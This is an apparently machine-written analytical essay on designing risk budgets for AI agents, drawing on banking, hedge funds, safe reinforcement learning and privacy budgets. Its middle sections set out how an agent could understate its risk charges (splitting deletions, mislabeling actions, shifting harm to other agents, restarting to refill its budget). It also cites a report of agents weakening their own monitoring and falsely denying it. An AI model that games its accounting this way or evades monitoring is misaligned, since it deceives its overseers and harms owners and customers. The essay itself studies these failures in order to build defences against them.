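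None of these tests gave a model a remaining allowance of risk, and none compared a visible balance with a hidden one under the same limit, so the evidence that a visible risk budget distorts a language model's choices is indirect. A useful test would enforce the same external limit on every agent, show the balance to only half the agents and vary how much work remained. If the theory is right, the agents that could see their balance would take the worst risks at the end.

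### Ways to reduce the distortion

The most direct remedy for spending down is to credit the agent for what it leaves unused. Suppose the ten-job agent receives three points per unspent unit, equal to the harm a unit of damage does to the owner. The table shows the smallest gain for which the agent should go fast under this credit, under the original rule, and under a simple penalty of three points per unit of damage.

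| Rule | Nine jobs to come | Four jobs to come | Last job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit of one unit, no credit | 0.61 | 0.34 | Any gain |
| Hard limit of one unit, three points for an unspent unit | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Price of three points per unit of damage, no hard limit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The credit corrects the choice at the last job but makes the agent more cautious before that, because the agent can now use a saved unit to earn points on later jobs and still get the credit if the unit isn't lost. The owner may welcome the extra caution if the limit really is hard. If the limit was only a rough guide, penalizing damage without setting a limit gives better choices throughout, though it allows up to ten units of damage in a single run.

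Within the limit, a credit and a penalty give the agent the same incentives, because losing a three-point credit for each unit of damage is equivalent to a three-point penalty. They differ once the budget is gone, when the agent has no more credit to lose but can still be penalized. Combining a hard limit with a penalty that continues past it therefore discourages the agent both from spending down the budget and from exceeding it. To set the penalty, the owner has to know roughly how bad a unit of damage is, and many owners adopt a budget to avoid working that out. Even a low penalty, though, would stop the agent from taking a 10% chance of damage for a gain of 0.01.

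Government experience suggests that credit for unspent budget can work. The US Department of Justice may carry unused information technology money into the next year, and Liebman and Mahoney found neither a year-end surge in spending nor a fall in quality there, although the quality result rests on few contracts. In their calibrated model, if agencies could carry over money without restriction, Congress could get the same value from 87 cents as it now gets from a dollar. Allowing carryover for only three months would achieve almost three-quarters of that gain. Carryover does not work if Congress cuts the next budget by the amount carried over, so an owner who offers an agent credit has to honour it.

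Penalties that keep rising solve the overdraft problem only if the agent counts them in full. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty for the very dissatisfied user would not change the assistant's choice, because the assistant can't lose more than its balance. They propose rewarding an outcome that the risky action can never produce. At the last step with a balance of 10, an extra reward of more than 8 points for a neutral user would make the assistant ask for more detail. But asking is worth only 1 point to the user, while the moderate answer is worth 7. If the assistant's score can go below zero to include the whole loss, it gives the moderate answer without any extra reward.

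They also suggest having the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future reward to protect. The less the safe action improves the agent's chance of survival, the further ahead the agent has to look. For agents that work on one task after another, an owner could achieve something similar by letting the consequences of one run carry into the next.

Hiding the balance removes a figure the agent might treat as an entitlement, but it also prevents the agent from saving its budget for a valuable last job. The underlying incentive remains, because an agent that remembers its accidents and knows the limit can work out its balance. If the main worry is that the agent will use up its remaining budget before the run ends, hiding the end of the run may be better, since the agent then values its budget the same throughout. This is practical for a stream of small requests, but much less practical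 for a task with an obvious last step.

The instructions given with the balance may also help. In their prompt for token budgets, Lamb and colleagues tell the agent to state in advance how much the next step will use, and to think enough to act well but no more. A similar instruction for risk would make clear that the budget is an upper limit. This is easy to try, but it depends on the agent following the instruction even when a risky action would earn more.

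### Whether spending the budget is a fault

An agent that spends a well-set budget is doing what its owner asked, which answers much of this worry. A limit of one unit means damage up to one unit is acceptable, so an owner who chose that figure carefully should be no more troubled by an accident on the last job than by one on the first. An agent that finishes every run with its budget intact has probably given up points that the owner wanted, just as the models in Wang and colleagues left problems unsolved when they had enough actions to finish them.

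On this view, an agent that risks a unit of damage for 0.01 points has exposed a gap in its instructions. The owner cared about damage below the limit but gave the agent no reason to avoid it. The owner should add a penalty for that damage, since hiding the balance would only make the gap harder to notice.

The reply is strong for budgets that owners intend the agent to use, such as an allowance for failed experiments. It is weaker for emergency reserves, because the owner hopes not to need them. It also does not apply to recklessness caused by limited liability, since those losses fall outside what the owner agreed to accept.

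The reply also depends on the charges being accurate. If an agent uses only half its budget, the real damage stays within the limit even when the charges are half what they should be. An agent that uses its whole budget has no such margin, so any undercharging means more damage than the owner accepted.

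## Whether the risk charged can be understated

A risk budget limits recorded risk, so an agent gains as much from lowering the recorded charge as from lowering the risk itself. Suppose the ten-job agent works under a hard limit of one unit and has an accident on job three. If the account records the accident, the agent has to do the last seven jobs safely. If it doesn't, the agent can keep working fast until the next accident and earn an average of 5.2 extra points. Avoiding the accident would have gained the same 5.2 points, but that requires a safer way of working fast, while keeping it off the account may require only changing a label.

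### Six ways to lower a charge

If the account ignores small charges, an agent can avoid a charge by splitting one act into many small ones. Suppose the software charges one unit for deleting 1,000 customer records but nothing for deleting fewer than 50. An agent could delete all 1,000 without being charged by using 21 commands that each delete at most 49. Similar gaps were exploited with coupons in Chen's tests and with small orders in Mohammadi's simulation.

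An agent can also understate risk by mislabeling an action, such as calling a deletion a read. Under the rules of Pan and colleagues, a tool with a base charge of 6 uses 13.2 of the budget for an irreversible deletion and 4.8 for a read. If the software relied on the agent's labels, a budget of 20 would cover four deletions labeled as reads instead of one labeled correctly.

Changing the *risk model* lowers every charge at once. Suppose 40 of the last 400 fast jobs ended in accidents (10%), but only two of the last 50 did (4%). With a probability budget of 0.2, the agent can do two fast jobs at the 10% rate or five at the 4% rate. If the true rate is still 10%, five fast jobs carry a 41% chance of at least one accident. Understating risk this way is hard to distinguish from honest estimation, because someone who argues for the shorter record may sincerely believe that recent jobs are more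 representative.

Harm can also appear after the account closes. Suppose a quick patch hides any accident's damage until three jobs later. The account closes after job ten, so it never records accidents on the last three jobs. If the agent does all three fast, those accidents average 0.3 units in total. A probability account would still charge for those jobs.

An agent's account can also understate the risk when harm is charged elsewhere. Suppose the agent hands five of its jobs to a second agent that has its own limit of one unit. If each works fast until its first accident, both stay within their limits, but together they do two units of damage in 17% of runs. An agent can also keep harm off its account by persuading an employee to run a dangerous command, if the account charges only for what the agent runs itself.

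The last method concentrates harm in outcomes that the risk measure does not count. For example, a bet might pay $5,000 with a probability of 99.1% and lose $1 million with a probability of 0.9%. It loses about $4,000 on average, but its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss because more than 99% of outcomes are gains. If the rare loss grows to $10 million, the value-at-risk stays the same, while the 99% conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst 1% of outcomes, rises from about $900,000 to about $9 million.

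### The London Whale

The best-known case of a changed risk model comes from JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. By early 2012 its London traders, one of whom rivals nicknamed the "London Whale", held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts.

According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013), a growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days running in January 2012. Executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. At the end of the month, the office managing the portfolio switched to a new value-at-risk model, which lowered its reported figure from $132 million to $66 million even though the traders had not cut their positions to match.

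The lower figure gave the office room to keep buying. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March, and the portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank abandoned the new model in May and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The bank's own task force found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeller had meant to use their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The task force also described pressure to approve the model quickly while the office was over its limit. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced these findings, records that a board review committee agreed with their substance and recommended that the board receive more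 systematic reports on model approval and on responses to breached limits.

None of this proves that anyone deliberately built a false model. Traders who were already over their limit would have complained immediately about an error that doubled the figure, but an error that halved it solved their problem. People look harder for mistakes that hurt them, so the honest mistakes that go uncorrected tend to be ones that lower the charge.

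In February 2012 a separate calculation put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the result as garbage. The subcommittee also concluded that traders had valued their positions at favourable prices to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of losses. These false prices kept past losses out of the accounts, which was a different and less innocent way to understate risk than using a model that lowered the estimate of future losses.

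### Banks that report their own risk

Banks understate risk more often when they have more to gain from it. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) examined how often banks exceeded the risk levels they had reported for their own trading. Banks had substantially more of these violations in the quarter after their equity capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) fell. In the paper's first draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in capital went with three times as many violations.

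The pattern was strongest in banks with large trading operations and at times of high risk across the financial system. But even models built in good faith do badly at such times, and a falling market can both reduce a bank's capital and make its losses harder to predict. To separate these effects from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues use a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of underreporting jumps. Their results at that point support the view that banks underreport risk to save capital.

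*Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found similar behaviour in lending. Among banks lending jointly to the same borrower in a loan syndicate, those with less capital reported lower risk estimates. Differences between borrowers can't easily explain this. The link with capital also held after accounting for lasting differences between banks, so it does not just reflect some banks being more optimistic than others.

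The ten-job agent has the same incentive. Hiding the accident on job three is worth 5.2 points if the accident would use up the agent's last unit, but only 1.5 points if the agent would have another unit left. An owner who can check only some of the records should therefore start with those of agents that are almost out of budget.

### Fund managers who hide rare losses

Fund managers can profit from the gap in value-at-risk even when no regulator uses it, because investors also judge risk by what has happened so far. Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100 million fund and each year makes a fair bet with all of it, gaining 10% with probability 10/11 and otherwise losing everything. The manager has a 91% chance of reporting a 10% gain after one year and a 62% chance of doing so five years in a row. If the fee is 20% of gains, the manager earns at least $2 million in each good year, although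 the bet earns the investors nothing on average even before fees.

Foster and Young (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, show that under any fee structure that doesn't penalize underperformance, unskilled managers can collect fees at least as high, per dollar of expected returns, as those of the most skilled. Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, a letter responding to the economist Raghuram Rajan, notes that these managers get paid before the fund collapses. Rajan had suggested deferring bonuses, but in the example above, the unskilled manager would still have a 62% chance of being paid in full after a five-year wait.

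In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that postponed bonuses and clawbacks, which let investors recover pay after a loss, will not stop managers from gaming their fees unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Another version of the paper reports that unskilled managers can capture a sizable share of the fees even if they face outright penalties for poor performance. JPMorgan took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved in the Whale trades, and its board halved the chief executive's pay for the year, but the bank had already lost the money by then.

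Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more hopeful about contracts. In their model, managers may give up profitable strategies and take hidden tail risk to look more skilled than they are. Impatient managers are more likely to do this. Makarov and Plantin propose long-term contracts in which the pay dates depend on the manager's cumulative performance. This is compatible with Foster and Young's result, because a contract that encourages skilled managers to use their skill may still fail to screen out unskilled ones.

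An agent's clean record is weak evidence of low risk for the same reason. An agent that takes a 0.1% chance of disaster on every task would still finish 200 tasks without one 82% of the time. Judging the agent's risk requires seeing each action it took and what that action could have done, just as judging a manager's risk requires seeing the manager's positions.

### Falsification and optimization

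An agent may deliberately falsify a charge, or training may lead it towards actions whose risk the scorer underestimates. The account looks the same either way. Falsification requires access to the account, the labels on actions or the monitoring that supplies its data, so an owner can prevent it by closing off that access. Training can lead to understated charges without that access if the scorer makes mistakes. As the agent tries many actions and keeps those with high rewards and low charges, it keeps some whose charges are mistakenly low, even if it doesn't know which ones they are.

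Suppose the ten-job agent can choose among ten fast methods, each with a true accident rate of 10%, and its owner has estimated each rate from 100 past jobs. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low. If the agent picks the method with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 5.7%. A probability budget of 0.2 then appears to cover three fast jobs, which actually carry a 27% chance of an accident. With 100 methods to choose from, the lowest estimate averages 3.3%, though each method's true rate is still 10%. Searching more methods therefore makes the account less accurate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the agent chose among them.

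The same selection can happen without training. As InferenceGuard compares more continuations before keeping the best, it becomes more likely to keep one whose risk the predictor has underestimated.

Some cases are hard to classify. In October 2026 ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own activity. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the original behaviour might have been excessive persistence at a task, but had no satisfying explanation for it. Whatever the cause, a risk budget that relied on that monitoring would have recorded less risk afterwards.

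### Why learned cost estimates run low

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent's own training can cause risk to be understated. Many algorithms train a *cost critic*, a network that estimates the total safety cost still to come after each action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that these estimates are systematically too low, and that this is a main reason agents break their limits during training.

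When the agent is over its limit, one common kind of algorithm updates its estimate Q like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (c + γ × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here c is the cost just incurred, s′ is the next state, α is the size of the update and γ is the discount factor. The problem comes from taking the minimum. Every estimate contains some error, and even if the errors average zero, the smallest of several noisy estimates is on average no higher than the true minimum:

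E[min over a′ of (Q(s′, a′) + error)] ≤ min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The low figure then enters the estimate for the previous state, and through it the estimates for earlier states. An action with a high reward and an underestimated cost looks better than it is, so the agent takes it more often. Algorithms that gradually adjust a policy towards lower estimated costs have the same bias, because they also favour actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

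Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's estimates with the true costs, which they calculated by averaging 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method with the faster-reacting penalty described earlier. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs across several simulated environments.

Their remedy, MICE, adds a surcharge near places where the agent has already come to harm. It stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited, and compares the current state with the nearest ones in that memory:

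surcharge = √(sum over nearest stored states of K), where K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

A stored state identical to the current one contributes a K of 1, while one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the surcharge fades quickly with distance. MICE multiplies the surcharge by a weight β before adding it to the observed cost. The weight rises when the critic's estimate is too low and falls when it is too high. The ideal target value is unknown, so the algorithm substitutes the costs observed on recent runs.

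Gao and colleagues report that MICE significantly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the methods they compared it with. This supports their explanation that low risk estimates caused the earlier violations, but doesn't settle it, because adding to the estimated risk near known dangers would make most agents more careful whatever the cause. Gao and colleagues welcome some overestimation in dangerous regions because it discourages the agent from exploring them.

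The surcharge can't help with a danger the agent has never encountered, because the memory doesn't yet contain it. It also can't correct a cost that the environment reports wrongly, because the memory contains only states with a recorded cost above zero. If a detector misses every accident of one kind, MICE will never store the states where those accidents happen.

A critic that keeps learning may correct an underestimate, because the agent visits the states whose risk it underestimates and the resulting harm raises the estimate. A fixed scorer, such as a language model that rates each proposed action, repeats the same mistake, so an agent trained against it will keep exploiting that mistake until a person notices.

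### What each defence leaves open

If someone else sets the charges, the agent cannot relabel its actions or choose a more lenient risk model. But whoever sets them must be able to resist pressure. At JPMorgan, a review group separate from the traders let the error in their model through. The agent can also still find the scorer's mistakes. For the agent with ten fast methods, the simplest correction is to re-estimate the chosen method's accident rate from new jobs run after it was chosen. On average, that estimate will equal the true 10%, but running 100 new jobs will cause about ten accidents.

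If no such trial is possible, an owner can have two scorers independently estimate the risk of the same action, much as Plosser and Santos compared banks on the same borrowers, and use the higher estimate. This works badly if both scorers learned from the same data and share the same errors.

Charging the highest plausible rate for any unknown action removes the advantage of doing something the software does not recognise. An action can still be undercharged if the software misidentifies it. Suppose the charge is one unit for an unknown command and 0.1 for a routine backup script. An agent that puts the unknown command inside the backup script is charged only 0.1. The rule also sets a high charge for every new method, including safer ones, so an owner who relies on it needs a quick way to examine new actions and give them proper charges.

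Audits compare the charges with the losses that follow. The Basel rules have long used a simple version for banks that report a 99% value-at-risk. A bank's losses may exceed the reported figure on up to four trading days in a year of 250, and from the fifth it has to hold more capital. The table shows how well that test detects different errors if days are independent.

| Reported figure | Days with a loss above it | Chance of passing the test |
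|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1% | 89% |
| Exceeded twice as often as it should be | 2% | 44% |
| Half the true figure, with normally distributed returns | 12% | Less than one in a million |
| Misses a huge loss with a 0.9% daily chance | 0.9% | 92% |

The test counts the days on which losses exceed the stated risk and ignores the size of those losses. It quickly detects a figure that is far too low for ordinary days, but it is poor at detecting moderate understatement within a year, and it almost always passes a bet that rarely loses but loses heavily. Measuring the size of losses would help only after such a loss has occurred. An audit also misses harm that occurs after it closes or that falls on people whose losses the auditor does not record.

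To deter underreporting, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes this trade-off for banks, which get lower capital requirements now if they underreport their risks but face higher penalties later if a regulator finds out. For the ten-job agent, hiding the accident on job three gains 5.2 points. If audits catch one hidden accident in ten, the penalty has to exceed 52 points, more than twice the 20 points the agent can earn in a perfect run. A penalty that only lowers that run's score can't be large enough if the score can't go below zero. The penalty would have to reduce the agent's later budgets or enter its training as a negative score.

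*Coherent* risk measures prevent the understatement that the rare bet makes possible. They satisfy four rules: a position that loses at least as much as another in every case never gets a lower figure; doubling a position doubles its figure; adding a guaranteed loss raises the figure by exactly that loss; and the figure for a whole is never more than the sum of the figures for its parts. Conditional value-at-risk satisfies all four, so dividing a risk between several accounts cannot lower the total charge.

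A coherent measure can still understate the risk if the probabilities or losses that go into it are wrong. It does not correct a false label or count harm outside the account. It may even miss the rare bet if the owner estimates the risk from past results that happen to contain no loss. The owner can add a disaster that has not happened yet to the calculation, but the charge then depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the disaster and its probability.

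## When a budget should be refilled

A budget of one unit of damage allows one accident in total if nobody refills it, but one a day if the owner refills it every morning. The figure therefore means little unless the owner also states the *reset rule*, which sets when a spent budget is refilled and by how much.

Suppose the ten-job agent keeps working until it has done 100 jobs. Its budget is one unit, and it works fast whenever it has the unit and safely otherwise.

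| When the unit comes back | Expected reward | Expected damage | Most damage in 100 jobs | Most damage in any ten jobs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 110.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| After every tenth job | 165.1 | 6.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten jobs after the accident that used it | 153.9 | 5.4 | 10 | 1 |
| Whenever the agent chooses to start a new run | 200.0 | 10.0 | 100 | 10 |

Only the first rule fixes the total risk budget however long the agent works. It suits disasters the owner could not recover from, and the 2016 proposal for risk contracts used such a lifetime allowance. The rule is strict for ordinary work, because the agent can expect about ten fast jobs in its life, whether it has 100 jobs to do or 10,000. After its first accident it works safely forever, even if the owner repaired the damage long ago.

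Most methods in safe reinforcement learning refill the budget to the full amount d at the start of every episode. This is reasonable when an episode is a natural unit, such as one flight, but it doesn't limit the number of episodes. An agent that does its ten jobs once a day could cause 365 units of damage in a year, and would cause about 238 on average, without ever exceeding its limit of one unit per episode.

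### Refilling after survival

Refilling a probability budget after a run without accidents can make the limit ineffective. Suppose the owner allows a 20% chance of any accident, enough for two fast jobs, and restores the budget in full after every two jobs without one. The agent then does all ten jobs fast, in five pairs. Its chance of avoiding an accident is 0.81 for each pair and 0.81^5, or 35%, for all five. It therefore has a 65% chance of an accident, the same as with no limit.

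In general, if an agent uses an allowance of Δ in each of n periods, its chance of failing at some point is

1 − (1 − Δ)^n

which approaches 100% as n grows. The mistake is easy to miss because the owner refills the budget only in runs that have survived, so the record looks perfect every time. The correct allowance after two clean fast jobs is 1.2%, as the earlier formula for updating it shows.

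An owner who wants both refills and a fixed total has to make the refills small. To keep the chance of an accident over five periods to 20%, each period's allowance can be at most 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or 4.4%, which is too little for even one fast job. The refills could instead shrink, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and never add up to more than 20%, but after the first period the agent could work fast only occasionally, when a random draw allowed it. A full refill makes sense only if the owner accepts a steady *rate* of failure, in which case the limit should be stated as a rate.

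### Fixed intervals and rolling windows

With refills at fixed intervals, an agent can spend nearly two budgets in a short span around a refill. The ten-job agent might have an accident on job ten, get its unit back and have another on job eleven. An agent with ten units a day could cause ten units of damage just before midnight and ten more just after. The tendency to spend a balance before it expires makes the end of each period especially risky. But even if the ten-job agent ignores when the next refill is due and works fast whenever it has its unit, two accidents fall within ten consecutive jobs in about 19% of pairs of neighbouring periods.

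A *rolling window* prevents this by always counting the damage over the last ten jobs. After an accident on job ten, the agent has to work safely until job twenty. Over 100 jobs, the agent earns about 11 fewer points than with fixed intervals and does about 1.1 fewer units of damage. The long-run limit is still one unit for every ten jobs.

A rolling window also requires the agent to remember more, because it has to know when it spent each unit. With three units for every 100 jobs, an agent on fixed intervals has 400 combinations of job number and balance to consider, while an agent on a rolling window has 161,800 possible patterns of recent accidents.

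Engineers who run online services have long had to choose between these rules. Google's *Implementing SLOs* explains how to set an *error budget*, the number of failures a service may have in a period. A service that aims for 99.9% success and receives three million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors. When the budget runs out, teams commonly freeze risky changes until enough of it returns. Google recommends a four-week rolling window because users still remember an outage from the last day of one month when the next begins. Calendar periods fit business planning better, but halfway through a quarter nobody knows how many more requests will arrive, and so how many errors the budget will allow.

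One bad event can use most of the budget in a rolling window. In one of Google's examples, a 20-hour database failure uses 65% of the four-week budget. That share stays unavailable for four weeks and then returns almost at once, whether or not engineers have fixed the cause. Enforcement can also fail. Google acknowledges that the people involved sometimes disagree about applying the policy once the budget is gone. It advises loosening the target if the service misses it but customers are satisfied, which is sensible if the original target was too strict. But if an owner loosens the limit every time the agent reaches it, the effect is the same as refilling the budget.

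Mohammadi notes that short windows limit bursts and longer ones limit slow campaigns, so an owner may want both, such as limits of one unit in any ten jobs and three in any hundred. The longer limit is hard to set. Mohammadi simulated an attack that waited for refills, and a single account over all three periods, with a flat limit of 1.5 times the company's tolerance, either shut down purchasing or made no difference.

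### The refill hidden in discounting

Some budgets refill themselves through their arithmetic. When later safety costs count for less than earlier ones, the limit that Sootla and colleagues start from is

c(0) + γ × c(1) + γ² × c(2) + … ≤ d, with γ < 1

The unspent part of d never rises. But a cost at step t counts for only γ^t of its actual size, so the agent can afford a larger cost than that unspent part suggests. Dividing the unspent part by γ^t gives the balance z(t) in current units, which follows the rule

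z(t+1) = (z(t) − c(t)) / γ, with z(0) = d

If γ is 0.99, an untouched balance grows by about 1% per step. It doubles after ln(2) / −ln(0.99) steps, or about 69, and after 459 steps it is 100 times its original size. An agent that waits that long may do 100 times the damage its original budget allowed, all in one step.

An agent can also keep its balance level by spending the same amount c at every step. This requires z = (z − c) / γ, which gives c = (1 − γ) × z. With γ at 0.99, the agent may therefore spend 1% of its original budget at every step indefinitely. After 1,000 steps it has done ten times the damage that d seems to allow, though the discounted total is still below d.

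This refill is proportional to the balance, like interest, so an empty balance never refills. If the ten-job agent starts with one unit and has an accident on its first job, its balance stays at zero. If it first does 69 jobs safely, it has two units, so it can have an accident and still have one left. The rule rewards the agent for postponing damage, even if an accident on job 70 harms the owner just as much as one on job 1.

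Suppose a task has a fixed 1% chance of ending after each step. The discounted sum of safety costs with γ = 0.99 is then the average total cost over the possible end times. A budget on that sum limits only the average, so an unusually long run can do far more damage. A designer who wants a firm limit on the total should leave safety costs undiscounted. This need not change how the agent values future rewards, because reward and safety cost can have separate discount factors, as they do in the work of Sootla and colleagues.

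### Refilling after a new peak

Under a drawdown limit, an investor refills the budget by making money, and a new peak restores it in full. A new peak also raises the floor, so the investor cannot store up refills. The limit applies to the distance from the peak, not the sum of all losses. With a 10% limit, an account could fall from 100 to 95 and climb back twenty times, losing 100 in all, without breaking it.

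Hedge funds use the same running peak to calculate fees. A manager typically receives 20% of any gains above the fund's highest past value, the *high-water mark*. If the fund falls from 100 to 80, it has to gain 25% before the manager can earn another performance fee.

Such a contract gives the manager a share of gains but not of losses. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, show that this encourages gambling only when the manager's horizon is finite. In their model, a manager with no fixed end date keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets, even if the manager is indifferent to risk. A loss would delay all future fees, so the manager has a reason to avoid it. The ten-job agent similarly accepts poor risks only when it knows the end is near.

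Later models add the risk of losing the job. *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (Drechsler, 2010) finds that a manager reduces risk after losses if investors are quick to close the fund or the manager has poor alternatives, and otherwise takes more risk. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang) also finds that managers usually cut back after losses to keep the fund alive. Among actual funds, however, *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* finds that managers are less inclined to raise risk after poor results if their pay depends on a high-water mark or if their fund is in little immediate danger of closing. The second finding suggests that a threat of closure may encourage gambling more than it prevents it.

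An agent's owner has to choose carefully what the peak measures. The ten-job agent's points never fall, so every job sets a new record, and a refill at each record would restore the budget after every job. Suppose the owner subtracts five points for each accident. An agent that completes two clean fast jobs and then has an accident on the third drops from 4 points to 1, and needs four safe jobs to pass its old peak. The agent then has to recover before its budget is refilled, but it can still earn permission to do more damage by doing ordinary work.

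### Privacy budgets that renew every day

Apple's system for collecting user data shows what frequent refills can do. It used *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to data so that a report reveals little about any one person. If the privacy loss is ε, any given report is at most e^ε times as likely with one value of the person's data as with another. Losses from separate reports add up, so software can deduct them from a budget.

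Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took the software apart to find out how it managed that budget. Each item of data had a loss of only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 across four kinds of data and renewed that allowance every day, which permitted a loss of 5,840 over a year. A loss of 1 limits the ratio to about 2.7, while a loss of 16 permits a ratio of nearly nine million. These figures are upper limits. The feature that used one of the four kinds of data was not yet active on Macs, which reduced the daily maximum there to 6. Apple also sent the reports without user or device identifiers, which may have made them harder to combine.

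Unused allowance also carried over. After 20 days without typing an emoji, a user had a balance of 20, and the system could send ten emoji reports in one day instead of one. Carryover removes the incentive to use up a budget before it expires, but it allows larger bursts unless the owner caps the stored balance.

The refill itself could change. Tang and colleagues twice saw the balance jump for no reason they could identify, and found that anyone with full administrator access could raise it. The daily allowance for newly typed words doubled between two versions of the software.

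The digital rights organisation Access Now argues that a privacy budget must be permanent, so a company that has used it up can never again ask questions about the same data. This still allows a refill when there is new data. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen et al., 2025) describes a draft web standard for measuring advertising in which the browser divides a user's data into periods, such as weeks, and gives each period its own budget. Each new week's data therefore comes with a new budget, but whatever was used from earlier weeks' budgets is not restored.

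A refill is easier to justify when the new allowance puts something new at risk. An agent that experiments on a fresh, disposable copy of a database can reasonably have a fresh budget, but if it serves the same customers as yesterday, any harm it does adds to what they have already suffered. This test is imperfect even for privacy, because a person's habits last longer than a week, and small privacy losses over many weeks can still reveal them.

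### Refilling by human approval

Requiring a person to approve each refill limits the total budget only if that person sometimes refuses. If the owner of the ten-job agent grants a new unit after every accident, the agent does all ten jobs fast.

In Mohammadi's design, when a person approves an action that exceeds the budget, the software records its risk as a separate exception and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. The owner can later see how much risk came from exceptions. If the approval refilled the budget instead, that risk would look like normal use. By contrast, when JPMorgan temporarily raised its value-at-risk limit, any trade could use the extra room.

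An approval is also more useful if it depends on a repair. In extreme cases, Google's teams put off all other work until the service is back within its target and they have taken steps to make a repeat less likely. An owner could likewise refill an agent's budget only after finding out why the last accident happened.

### Agents that can renew their own budgets

If every run starts with a full budget, an agent that can end a run can refill its own budget. After an accident on job three, the ten-job agent could end the run and start a new one with the remaining seven jobs. If it did this after every accident, it could do all ten jobs fast and never exceed one unit in any run. Handing the work to a fresh copy has the same effect.

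Fund managers can similarly close a fund that is far below its high-water mark and start another. RealClearMarkets' *Hedge Fund Heads Gear Up For Next Acts* (2010) reported that some managers were closing losing funds and asking old and new investors for fresh capital. Many had to agree to make up past losses before charging a performance fee again. Lan and colleagues compare closing a fund and starting another with negotiating a lower high-water mark, and find that the option is valuable to managers.

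The option can change behaviour even if nobody uses it. In the published version of the earlier model, Drechsler (2014) finds that being able to walk away makes managers take more risk, although in many cases they never gain by leaving. The same would be true of an agent. At the first of ten jobs, an agent that cannot restart should take a 10% chance of losing its unit only for a gain above 0.61. If it could start a fresh copy by giving up 2 points, it would lose at most 2 points with the unit, and would take that chance for any gain above 0.2. Counting restarts would not reveal this effect, because the agent takes more risk even in runs where it never restarts.

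The simplest safeguard is to keep the record of spending where a restart will not erase it. *Attribution Reporting*, another draft specification for measuring advertising, requires browsers to keep their rate-limit records when they clear a site's other data. Otherwise, a site could reset its own limits at will.

When one agent hands work to another, the owner also has to decide what happens to the remaining risk budget. This would come up if the ten-job agent gave its last five jobs to a second agent.

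| What the second agent receives | Expected reward | Chance of two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh unit | 18.19 | 17% |
| Nothing, because the first agent keeps the unit | 14.10 | 0 |
| Whatever the first agent has left after job five | 16.51 | 0 |

Inheriting the remaining balance gives the same result as if one agent had done all ten jobs, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. If both agents start at once and each receives a copy of the current balance, each has a full unit, and the result is the same as in the first row. The software has to transfer the balance instead of copying it, or let both agents draw on one account. Mohammadi proposes tokens that represent amounts of risk, which an agent has to spend and cannot merely show. The 2016 risk contracts also deduct the chance that the recipient will break the terms.

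Making a successor inherit a spent budget can be too strict when the successor has been repaired or works for someone else. A possible compromise comes from the funds in the 2010 report, which tie the record of losses to the investor who bore them. Similarly, if an agent has damaged a customer's data, the budget for that customer could stay spent whichever copy of the agent comes next, while a new customer's budget would start full. The owner would still need to track the total across customers, because many full budgets can add up to a large risk.

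A shared budget is vulnerable when new identities are easy to create. Tholoniat and colleagues show that separate privacy budgets for each website protect users less than intended, even if the sites do not collude, because one site's results can influence the data that another later collects. But if all sites share one budget, an attacker can drain it by registering many fake sites. Their solution keeps the shared budget, adds a quota for each site, and caps how many quotas a single user action can activate. The amount an attacker can use then grows with real user activity, not with the number of fake sites.

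An owner could apply this to agents by releasing part of a shared budget only when a customer requests a job. An agent would then gain nothing by copying itself, unless it could also fake the requests.
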